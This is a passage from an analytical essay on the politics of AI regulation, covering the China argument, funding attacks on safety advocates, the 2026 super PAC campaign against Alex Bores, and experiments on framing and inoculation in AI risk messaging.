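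Of the three, the forced-choice question comes closest to a stress test, because it includes the opponents' main claim and a majority still favors rules. But it states that claim mildly, presenting the loss of the lead only as a possibility and omitting what an advertisement would mention, such as Chinese weapons or surveillance. "Stricter rules" is also vague, so respondents can imagine whichever rules seem sensible to them. Naming a pause or a ban on superintelligence would make the burden on American companies look larger and the answer harder to predict.

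In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called American leadership extremely or very important. This is a concern for advocates because the message is strongest with the party whose senators broke ranks over the moratorium. Pew also found that 36% of Americans think China is already ahead, while 12% think the United States is. People who think China is ahead might feel they have less to lose from rules, or they might feel more urgency about catching up. Advocates could use a two-sided test to find out which.

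Advocates cannot answer the China argument with polls alone, because someone who fears dangerous AI should also care if rules just moved its development to a country without such rules. This concern is minor for a law that requires companies to publish safety plans, but it grows with stricter policies, and anyone proposing a pause needs a plan for getting China to accept one too.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

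In November 2025 Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed that public distrust of AI came from a $1 billion propaganda effort by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) traces the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with catastrophic AI risk.

It is well documented that much of the funding for AI safety advocacy comes from a few donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. By far the largest is Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Others include Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, who has since been convicted of fraud. Opponents can use this funding to attack advocates who present themselves as a purely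 popular movement.

Sacks inferred that the $1 billion funded a coordinated propaganda campaign. But that total covers money spent to study or reduce the risk, and some of it paid for technical research, including work at AI companies, so it is not a propaganda budget. A list of groups that use similar language also doesn't prove that anyone coordinates them. As evidence that the money had changed minds, Sacks pointed out that 83% of people in China think AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with only 39% of Americans. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including how people answer questions about national projects.

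Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave a better reply than the usual protest about motives. He told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If donors had created the public's distrust, one would expect people to repeat the donors' fears. Adelstein added that a risk should not be dismissed because wealthy people agree that it is serious. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said that the organization supported nonpartisan work and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks.

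The charge also leads to a comparison that does not help Sacks, because the safety movement's main donors are publicly known, while Build American AI does not have to name its own.

### Whether Anthropic wants rules for its own benefit

A month earlier, Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and blamed it for state laws that hurt start-ups. Anthropic had lobbied for regulation and endorsed SB 53, but its motive can only be inferred. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He was right about the text of the law. Its main duties fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors, so it would be a poor way to hurt smaller ones.

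Better evidence of self-interest appeared in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model. The court would consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer and the public, but the bill does not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market. The bill would also override the California, New York and Illinois AI laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

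This supports a different charge from the one Sacks made. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would be unlikely to propose such light rules. Hashim thinks Anthropic, which the Trump administration had targeted, was protecting itself from the government. Light federal rules can still benefit a large company if they come first and block stronger ones, as partial concessions have done for other industries. Safety advocates, whom Sacks had treated as Anthropic's allies, were among the draft's harshest critics. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

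Advocates who rely on a company's support tie their credibility to its reputation. If they have cited Anthropic as proof that the industry accepts regulation, an opponent can point to the company's draft bill to argue that it wants very little.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025 OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Musk, one of its founders, who wanted to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit company. Its lawyers used the case to subpoena documents from several nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, and Encode, a small group that had worked to pass SB 53. In October Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said publicly that the subpoena covered his private messages about the bill, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees.

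Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company issued the subpoenas because Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the lawsuit, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was coordinating them. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate supporters of SB 53. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, also publicly criticised the subpoenas.

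Nobody disputes that OpenAI sent the demands. Its question about Musk was legitimate in a case against him, particularly when put to a group that had chosen to file a brief. But a request for funding records and messages with Musk would have answered it, and discussions of a state safety bill had little to do with OpenAI's structure. The breadth of the demand makes Calvin's interpretation plausible but doesn't prove it, because lawyers in large cases often ask for far more than they need. Whatever OpenAI intended, a company with billions of dollars can send a subpoena at almost no expense, while a nonprofit with a few employees has to hire a lawyer to answer it.

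A group can prepare for this by keeping its funding records in order, deciding in advance who will represent it, and not writing messages to officials that would embarrass it in court.

### The Chinese accounts posting about data centres

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. The operators of the first hid their location and wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese. They asked for short English comments and images saying that data centres were raising families' electricity bills, which accounts posing as Americans posted on X beside links to genuine news stories. The second group criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and OpenAI linked it to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been stolen.

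OpenAI can see its users' prompts, so its account of what they asked for is strong evidence, though outsiders cannot check it. OpenAI is less certain who the users were. It thinks the first group probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients, and it could not establish which institution the second group belonged to. It found that most of the posts drew little or no response and put the activity in the lowest category of a standard scale for how far such campaigns spread.

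The report links no American organisation to either group. The first group's posts were about electricity prices, which many Americans already worry about, and OpenAI calls the debate legitimate and says the accounts were exploiting existing concerns. None of the posts the report describes called for safety testing or a pause. An opponent could still use the narrow finding to make a broad accusation, as Reagan did with the nuclear freeze. OpenAI also has an interest in the subject, since it needs data centres and its president helps fund Leading the Future.

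A local campaigner accused of repeating Chinese propaganda can point out that OpenAI itself wrote that the operation does not appear to have shifted public opinion. That reply would be harder to make if the campaigner had shared one of the operation's posts, so it is worth checking who runs an account before sharing its posts.

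## The 2026 US elections and the campaign against Alex Bores

An industry that cannot persuade every legislator can try to end the career of one who sponsored a bill it dislikes, spending heavily to frighten the rest. In 2025 and 2026, a group of AI investors and executives tried this against Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

### The Fairshake model

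The cryptocurrency industry had already run this kind of campaign. Its super PAC, Fairshake, took money from Coinbase, Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz, and attacked candidates who wanted to regulate cryptocurrency. In 2024 it spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California, and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York. All three lost. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, thinks these defeats probably made many other candidates reluctant to propose rules for the industry.

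White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake also spreads fairly small sums among candidates who are going to win anyway, which rewards its friends and raises its success rate. After the 2024 elections, it claimed a success rate of 91%. A legislator who hears that figure and remembers what happened to Brown may decide that a bill on cryptocurrency is not worth the trouble.

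The group can make this threat cheaply because it attacks only a few people in each election, while hundreds have to wonder whether they are next. Most of the benefit to the group comes from bills that nobody introduces, so it is also hard to measure.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, the super PAC network that fought Bores, launched in August 2025 and drew on Fairshake's people and method. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reports that Josh Vlasto, one of the two men who run it, is also a spokesman for Fairshake. The other, Zac Moffatt, co-founded the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory, whose former staff appear throughout both campaigns. A group run by a Targeted Victory executive scored candidates on their support for the crypto industry, and Leading the Future's affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, has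 a questionnaire that could be used the same way.

The network wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, has given money. The network has raised more than $140 million in all. Its arm for Democratic races is Think Big, and its arm for Republican races is American Mission.

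Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. Public First supports stronger safeguards and both state and federal rules, and it also has an arm for each party. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the money not go to elections. That condition has a limited effect, because a donation for an organisation's other work frees the rest of its money for campaigning.

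The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors on both sides at more than $180 million by September 2026.

### Advertisements that left out AI

New York's 12th congressional district covers the middle of Manhattan and votes heavily Democratic, so the Democratic primary in June usually decides who represents it. The incumbent, Jerry Nadler, was retiring, and nearly a dozen people ran for the seat. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on an effective altruism forum, reports that Bores's campaign said Leading the Future had pledged $10 million to defeat him and that its founders wanted to "make an example" of him.

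Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on a first advertisement in December 2025. In January it spent $326,000 on a second, which accused Bores of making hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal agency that carries out deportations, during his years as an engineer at Palantir. When the second advertisement appeared, federal agents had just killed two people in Minneapolis, and the candidates were competing over who would fight President Trump hardest.

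City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) notes that Bores's time at Palantir overlapped with the company's contract with ICE. Bores said that he never worked on that contract, that he kept immigration work out of a Justice Department contract he did work on, and that he left because of Palantir's dealings with ICE. His stated reason for leaving is open to question, because the controversy began well before he left. A voter could reasonably ask why he had stayed, but the advertisement presented an overlap of dates as personal involvement. The advertisement's sponsors were also poorly placed to criticize Palantir, given Lonsdale's support. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had donated to the Republican arm, not to Think Big.

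This attack by Bores's opponents had nothing to do with whether companies should test their models. In 2012 the tobacco companies avoided arguing against cigarette taxes, but they still talked about the measure on the ballot. A supporter of Bores who had prepared answers about jobs, start-ups and China would not have needed them.

*Consider supporting Alex Bores* argues that the network kept quiet about AI because its position was wildly unpopular. The post's writer was raising support for Bores, but the network's other advertising fits this explanation. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online advertising campaigns. In Utah, Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. In Texas, another AI-funded advertisement praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA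 warrior". Both messages suited their audiences, and voters would not have learned from either one who was paying for it or why.

Bores's lawyers sent a cease-and-desist letter to Think Big and the television stations, complaining that the group had bought its airtime late on a Friday, when stations could no longer pull the ad for the weekend. Think Big kept running the ad. Vlasto demanded that Bores publish every detail of his work at Palantir, which gave reporters another reason to write about it.

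Bores did better when he talked about the people paying for the attack. He thanked the super PAC for its "partnership" in drawing attention to AI regulation, called its donors "AI Goliaths", and said the movement to counter them would start in his district. Cox and colleagues had recommended the same approach to California's tobacco campaigners, who mostly talked about health. The approach worked for Bores partly because voters could easily see why AI investors might dislike him.

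### A four-point defeat

By the primary on 23 June, Leading the Future had spent about $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, a little less than the sum of those figures. Other groups that favour AI safety rules brought the total on Bores's side to about $19 million. Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, gave $10 million in support of another candidate, Assembly member Micah Lasher.

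Lasher won 39.1% to 35.0%, according to the Associated Press count cited in AINauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. The margin was about 5,000 votes, which implies that roughly 120,000 people voted and that AI groups spent more than $200 per voter.

The winner, Lasher, was not an ally of Leading the Future. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher then pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI as Bores.

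Bores lost, as Leading the Future had wanted, but the winner had co-sponsored the same bill, the RAISE Act. The result still favoured Leading the Future, because a co-sponsor only adds a name to a bill, while Bores had written this one, negotiated over it and made it the centre of his campaign. Carson told The Information that the result was a "tactical defeat" for Public First. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation. His group had asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, but his view of the result was similar to Carson's.

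### What happened in November

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to Stan's count from White's tracker. Most of it went on the primaries, where the two main networks spent $50.7 million. After New York, Leading the Future became cautious. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, reports that the network had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October, about a week before the election, and had declared $34 million in cash. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

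In the end, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. The retreat also fits the other half of the Fairshake model, backing sure winners to build a record, so it does not prove that the network had lost confidence. But spending on candidates who were never in danger of losing does little for a group that wants to frighten legislators.

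Its largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million to help the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found in late October that she had received more than three times as much from pro-AI groups as any other candidate. He attributed this to the industry's need to keep allies rather than to any special record on AI. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who ran advertisements calling her "Data Center Darline".

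Public First described the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But its own Republicans did no better, since most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. *AISN #85* reports that Tomorrow Together, a smaller committee that supports candidates who want rules for AI and data centres, won all six races it entered (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). That may mean only that it picked likely winners, as with Fairshake's high win rates.

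Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million, less than a fifth of what it had raised but enough to fund the attack on Bores twice more. The public cannot easily see where the rest went because the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

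### The claim that the attack backfired

Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that OpenAI had subpoenaed, told Axios for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin thought the backlash lifted Bores "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Piper had argued on the eve of the primary that Fairshake's method works only on subjects that few voters follow, such as cryptocurrency. Americans are beginning to care a good deal about AI, Piper argued, so an attack paid for by AI companies gives its target a cause.

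The attack certainly produced a backlash among donors, since Public First exists to counter Leading the Future and spent nearly twice as much on the race. A backlash among voters is harder to establish. Early polls of a crowded primary mostly measure name recognition, and the undecided voters had to go to someone. City & State was already describing Bores and Lasher as the front-runners in January, when Think Big had spent less than $450,000. Free press coverage of the November announcement that Bores was the network's first target might have helped him by then. Polls taken before and after each wave of advertising could separate that effect from the effect of Public First's $15 million, but Calvin's remark supplies only a starting point.

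It is also possible that money did little for anyone. Voters in a well-known race hear about the candidates from reporters, debates and friends, so advertisements add less than they would in a race that few people follow. Bores had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him and still lost, to a candidate Rogelberg says was expected to win. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate in 2026, but he won. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Piper's explanation does not easily account for these results, because voters had not become more interested in cryptocurrency. Something else must have weakened Fairshake's model, unless its successes in 2024 owed more to that year's politics than to Fairshake.

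The national swing toward the Democrats is the obvious possible explanation. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives, by some measures their best result since Watergate. When Democrats do that well, most Republicans in close races lose, regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

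Anger over data centres explains more of the results on AI itself. Voters approved restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Merchant's *A generative election* (2026) cites an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) suggests that incumbents lost their seats because they supported AI. Newsweek had scored every member of Congress on AI, and it rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication as AI "boosters".

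That figure needs to be compared with the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, which Newsweek does not give. If most House Republicans were boosters, most of those who lost would be too. Republicans in Congress tend to support data centres and Democrats tend to oppose them, so a vote against Republicans looks like a vote against data centres even if voters were not thinking about the issue.

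The polls on how much AI mattered seem to disagree, mainly because the questions differ:

| Poll (2026) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue for your vote, in your own words | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% chose AI |
| Blue Rose Research, by June | Ranking of 39 issues | AI came 29th, after the largest rise of any issue |
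| Poll cited by Hiscott and Hendrycks, November | Were AI and data centres a factor in your vote for Congress? | 56% said crucial or major |

People will agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it, but few will think of it unprompted. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which reported the first two polls, concludes that AI played a small but meaningful part in the elections by feeding worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. It also points to how campaigns spent their own money, including on a Montana advertisement that showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. That advertisement was unusual, as most of the anger was about power prices, water and local building. People in a county that has banned a data centre may have little further interest in whether companies test their models.

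This evidence suggests that the attack on Bores failed to make him toxic, but there is little evidence that it nearly put him in Congress. It is safer to claim only that voters did not punish candidates for supporting AI rules. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race that same June after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

### Legislators who never introduce a bill

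The main audience for the campaign against Bores was other politicians rather than voters. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to them that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. State legislators elsewhere might find the New York result discouraging. Bores lost despite having a popular bill, national press coverage and $19 million of outside help, and a legislator in Ohio or Georgia cannot count on the coverage or the money.

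Public First sends the opposite signal, that sponsors of safety bills will have money behind them. Which signal is stronger depends on how legislators weigh the promise of financial support against the wish to avoid a fight, and a cautious legislator with many other bills to sponsor may prefer to avoid it. White notes that much of the cryptocurrency industry's leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs, and that the super PACs' losses have now reduced that leverage. Leading the Future never had a record of success like Fairshake's.

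Researchers could look for evidence of deterrence in several places. Deterrence should affect ambitious people most, so a researcher could compare state legislators who later ran for higher office with those who did not, and see whether the first group sponsored fewer strict AI bills after August 2025 than before. Early drafts would also help, since a frightened sponsor may keep the bill but remove the clause that would attract attention. Answers to Build American AI's questionnaire would be useful evidence if candidates who received it took softer positions than similar candidates who did not. Confidential interviews with staff could identify bills that were never drafted, though people rarely like to admit that a donor scared them.

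New York offers a small natural test of whether the campaign against Bores deters other legislators. Andrew Gounardes, Bores's co-sponsor, said that the sponsors would try to win back what Hochul had removed from the RAISE Act. If legislators who voted for the original in June 2025 now decline to sponsor the same release ban, one explanation is that they fear a similar campaign against them. Another is Hochul's opposition, but that would affect all legislators equally, so comparing ambitious legislators with settled ones would help separate the two explanations here too.

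The rise in state AI bills in 2026 and the Illinois law on catastrophic risk are evidence against a broad deterrent effect, though many of those bills dealt with subjects that were not Leading the Future's main concern. None of the three state laws on catastrophic risk forbids companies to release dangerous models. Deterrence could explain this, but two governors had already refused to accept such a ban.

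### The safety side's own liability

Advocates in the tobacco and oil campaigns nearly always had less money than their opponents, and in January Bores suggested he was in the same position, describing opponents with "endless resources". By June his side was no longer the poorer one, and the safety groups had also outspent their opponents nationally, by nearly $28 million to $22 million. The New York race therefore does not show how a candidate who supports AI restraint fares when no one counters the industry's spending, which is the situation most such candidates would face.

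The money also left Bores open to attack, because many voters who distrust AI companies do not distinguish between them, and his largest outside supporter had Anthropic behind it. Particle.news' *AI Money Floods NY‑12 Primary* reports that in a televised debate his rivals pressed him about industry backing and argued that his AI proposals would favour technology firms. Lasher made a similar argument in his victory speech, treating the two networks as a pair of companies fighting over a seat. His rivals could make this attack without spending anything, and it became stronger the more money Public First put behind Bores.

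The charge that Bores had help from Anthropic's allies would trouble some people who share the advocates' aims, unlike the Palantir charge. A supporter of strict testing could fairly ask whether a representative elected with that help would vote to block one of Anthropic's models. Bores could not refuse the help, because the law bars candidates from coordinating with super PACs, but he could have named in advance a rule that he supported and Anthropic opposed. Candidates in later races can cite the company's draft of a weak federal bill as an example, which Politico published in October, four months after the primary.

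## Experiments that set AI safety messages against opposing ones

The advertisements, the candidates and the national mood all affected voters in the New York race at once, so the result can't be used to tell which message influenced them. Researchers can separate these influences by showing different messages to randomly assigned groups and comparing their opinions afterwards. Most experiments on AI messages test only one side's case, which can mislead for reasons identified in research on other subjects.

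### Strong and weak frames

Early framing experiments showed each person only one of two rival frames, and often found large differences between the groups. For example, people tolerated a hate group's rally more after reading about free speech than after reading about public order. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman objected that voters in a real debate usually hear both sides. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), they tested frames against each other.

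One of Chong and Druckman's experiments concerned a proposal to limit building around a city. They first had a separate group rate possible arguments, then used the ratings to choose a strong and a weak frame for each side. The supporters' strong frame was open space, and their weak one was a sense of community. The opponents' strong frame was economic cost, and their weak one was that ordinary voters could not judge such a complicated matter. Chong and Druckman then randomly assigned participants to 17 conditions, which varied the frames people read and how often they read them.

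The strength of a frame mattered more than repetition. When people read strong frames from both sides, their opinions ended close to those of people who had read neither. A strong frame beat a weak one, and a weak frame could hurt its own side, because some people who compared the two moved further towards the strong one. A "strong" frame here is one that is persuasive, whether or not it is sound. The voters who turned against Proposition 29 after hearing that the money could leave California had met a strong frame in this sense.

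In 2010 Chong and Druckman extended the design by varying when people received the messages. Messages received together neutralised each other, as before. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about the first message as they read it tended to keep the opinion they had formed. A third study, in 2013, looked at counter-frames, which answer a frame people have already accepted. These worked best on people whose opinions were weak by the time they heard the counter-frame, and hearing the original frame repeatedly made people harder to shift.

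Opponents can therefore gain by sending the last message, when the audience has partly forgotten the issue. In New York, the American Innovators Network texted voters in the weeks before Hochul's deadline on the RAISE Act, half a year after a poll had found 84% support for the bill.

### Warning people in advance

Advocates who expect an attack can answer it in advance. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with vaccines. Advocates warn people that someone may try to mislead them, then show them a weakened version of the misleading argument and refute it.

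In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) first surveyed 1,000 Americans to find the most familiar and convincing opposing claim. It was that scientists do not agree that humans cause climate change. They took their version from a real petition, which claims that more than 31,000 American scientists reject the evidence of catastrophic warming. They then asked 2,167 online participants to estimate, before and after reading the study material, what share of climate scientists believe that humans are causing climate change. The true figure, which some participants saw as a pie chart, is 97%.

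| What participants saw | Average change in their estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A word puzzle | +0.4 |
| The 97% figure | +19.7 |
| The petition | −9.0 |
| The 97% figure, then the petition | about 0 |
| The 97% figure, a short warning, then the petition | +6.5 |
| The 97% figure, a detailed warning, then the petition | +12.7 |

The petition erased the entire gain from the true figure. The short warning, which said that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics, preserved a third of the gain. The detailed warning preserved two-thirds. It added that the names on the petition included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and that fewer than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate science.

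Republicans who read the figure and then the petition ended about 8 points lower than they had started, while Democrats and independents ended slightly higher, a difference the averages did not show. The size of the Republican drop is uncertain because the six groups included only 390 Republicans in total.

Later studies have been less encouraging. Williams and Bond (2020), in *A preregistered replication of "Inoculating the public against misinformation about climate change"*, repeated the experiment with 792 people after publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan. They confirmed that the 97% figure raised estimates, and that people who received the inoculation still gave higher estimates after reading the misinformation. But the inoculation protected people no better than the 97% figure alone.

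Maertens, Anseel and van der Linden, in *Combatting climate change misinformation*, had more success, although one of them had led the original study. They waited a week before showing people the misinformation. By then the effect of the 97% figure had partly faded, but the protection from the inoculation had not. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, reported that a different technique, explaining misleading methods of argument, reduced the influence of those methods, but Schmid-Petri and Bürger could not reproduce the result in 2021. Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, tried six kinds of inoculation on 6,816 people and found almost no protection.

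There is also little evidence about how long inoculation's protection lasts. The meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combines 42 studies with 42,530 participants, and 35 of those studies measured the effect immediately. Inoculation probably helps a little against a false claim that advocates can predict in detail, such as the claim that SB 1047 would send developers to jail for honest mistakes, but it cannot refute a sound objection.

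Campaigners for AI restraint also lack a fact like the 97% figure to protect. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, and their mean estimate was 16%. Campaigners can cite these numbers to argue for caution, but their opponents can cite them too.

### Jobs, children and extinction

The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, worked with two partner organisations to find out which warnings about AI would make people most likely to act. Their study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025), tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk (including human extinction), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

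People who rate messages one by one in a poll often rate nearly all of them highly. Trippenbach and colleagues avoided this with maximum difference scaling, which forces a choice. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Respondents saw each message about three times, and their choices gave each one a score relative to the others.

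Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, whose scores varied least with wording. Messages about weapons scored modestly and did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method measures only relative appeal. A respondent who found all 18 messages persuasive would still have had to pick some as the least compelling, so the result does not show that talk of extinction puts people off. One badly worded message can also lower a theme's score. Mental health scored below average mainly because of a single message about an AI therapist, and without that message its score was neutral.

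Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no link to their own lives. They admit they have no direct evidence that this happens with AI. They also consider the objection that nuclear war threatens everyone too, yet *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about it, affected public opinion. They answer that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered cities burning in the Second World War. If that is right, extinction messages fail partly because people know of no similar event, and a real incident could change that.

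Nobody in the survey read an opponent's reply, which matters most for the winning theme, jobs, because opponents of AI rules use it too. The poll that the California Chamber of Commerce promoted against SB 1047 opened with a promise of up to 11 million jobs. Jobs may therefore be a strong frame for both sides, and strong frames tended to cancel out in Chong and Druckman's experiments. Another problem is that people in Seismic's focus groups who feared losing work to AI rarely saw it as a political question. They thought it was up to them to retrain.

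Messages about children are harder to rebut, but a government can satisfy them with minor measures. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and teenage suicides will lead to testing requirements, audits and liability rules that also cover catastrophic risks. They concede that the campaign could stall after winning only parental controls, much as the test-ban campaign lost momentum once fallout declined.

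### Longer accounts of the danger

People who spend more time on the argument for catastrophic risk change their views, at least for a while. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found this while testing whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", affects what readers believe about it. Among 718 participants, the choice of words made little or no difference. To check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind, they gave another 97 people excerpts from three published articles about severe dangers from AI, and those readers' views shifted substantially.

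The experiment's conditions were favourable to a warning. Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50, tested them on each article, and excluded anyone who scored below seven out of nine, which secured more attention than a campaign usually can. Nobody read a rebuttal, and participants answered the final questions straight after reading.

An event at Harvard University in March 2026 came closer to a debate. Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the danger of superintelligence. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that models trained on human writing might understand human values better. The audience also asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public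 Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of identical surveys taken before and after.

About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median crossed from one range into the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents did not change their answer.

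Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. These groups are too small to support strong conclusions, but the pattern fits the idea that people who already know the arguments are harder to persuade in either direction.

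The audience had chosen to come to a talk with that title. Before it started, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. There was no comparison group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although the surveys were anonymous. Soares gave the talk and co-authored the results. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later, and their views in the same hour are weak evidence of how much of any change would last through an opposing campaign.

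In experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk from AI made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms that AI already causes. The results suggest that, contrary to what critics sometimes say, talk about extinction does not distract from those harms.

### Beliefs move more than support for rules

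People can change their minds about AI without changing much about what they want governments to do. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly gave 2,142 Americans a positive account of AI's effect on the environment (how it saves energy), a negative account (how much electricity it uses), or none. Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100.

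The negative account lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points, and the positive account raised it by 21. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed far less. It was about 42 among people who read nothing. The negative account raised it by about 5 points, and the positive account lowered it by about 4, though that drop could be due to chance. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made almost no difference.

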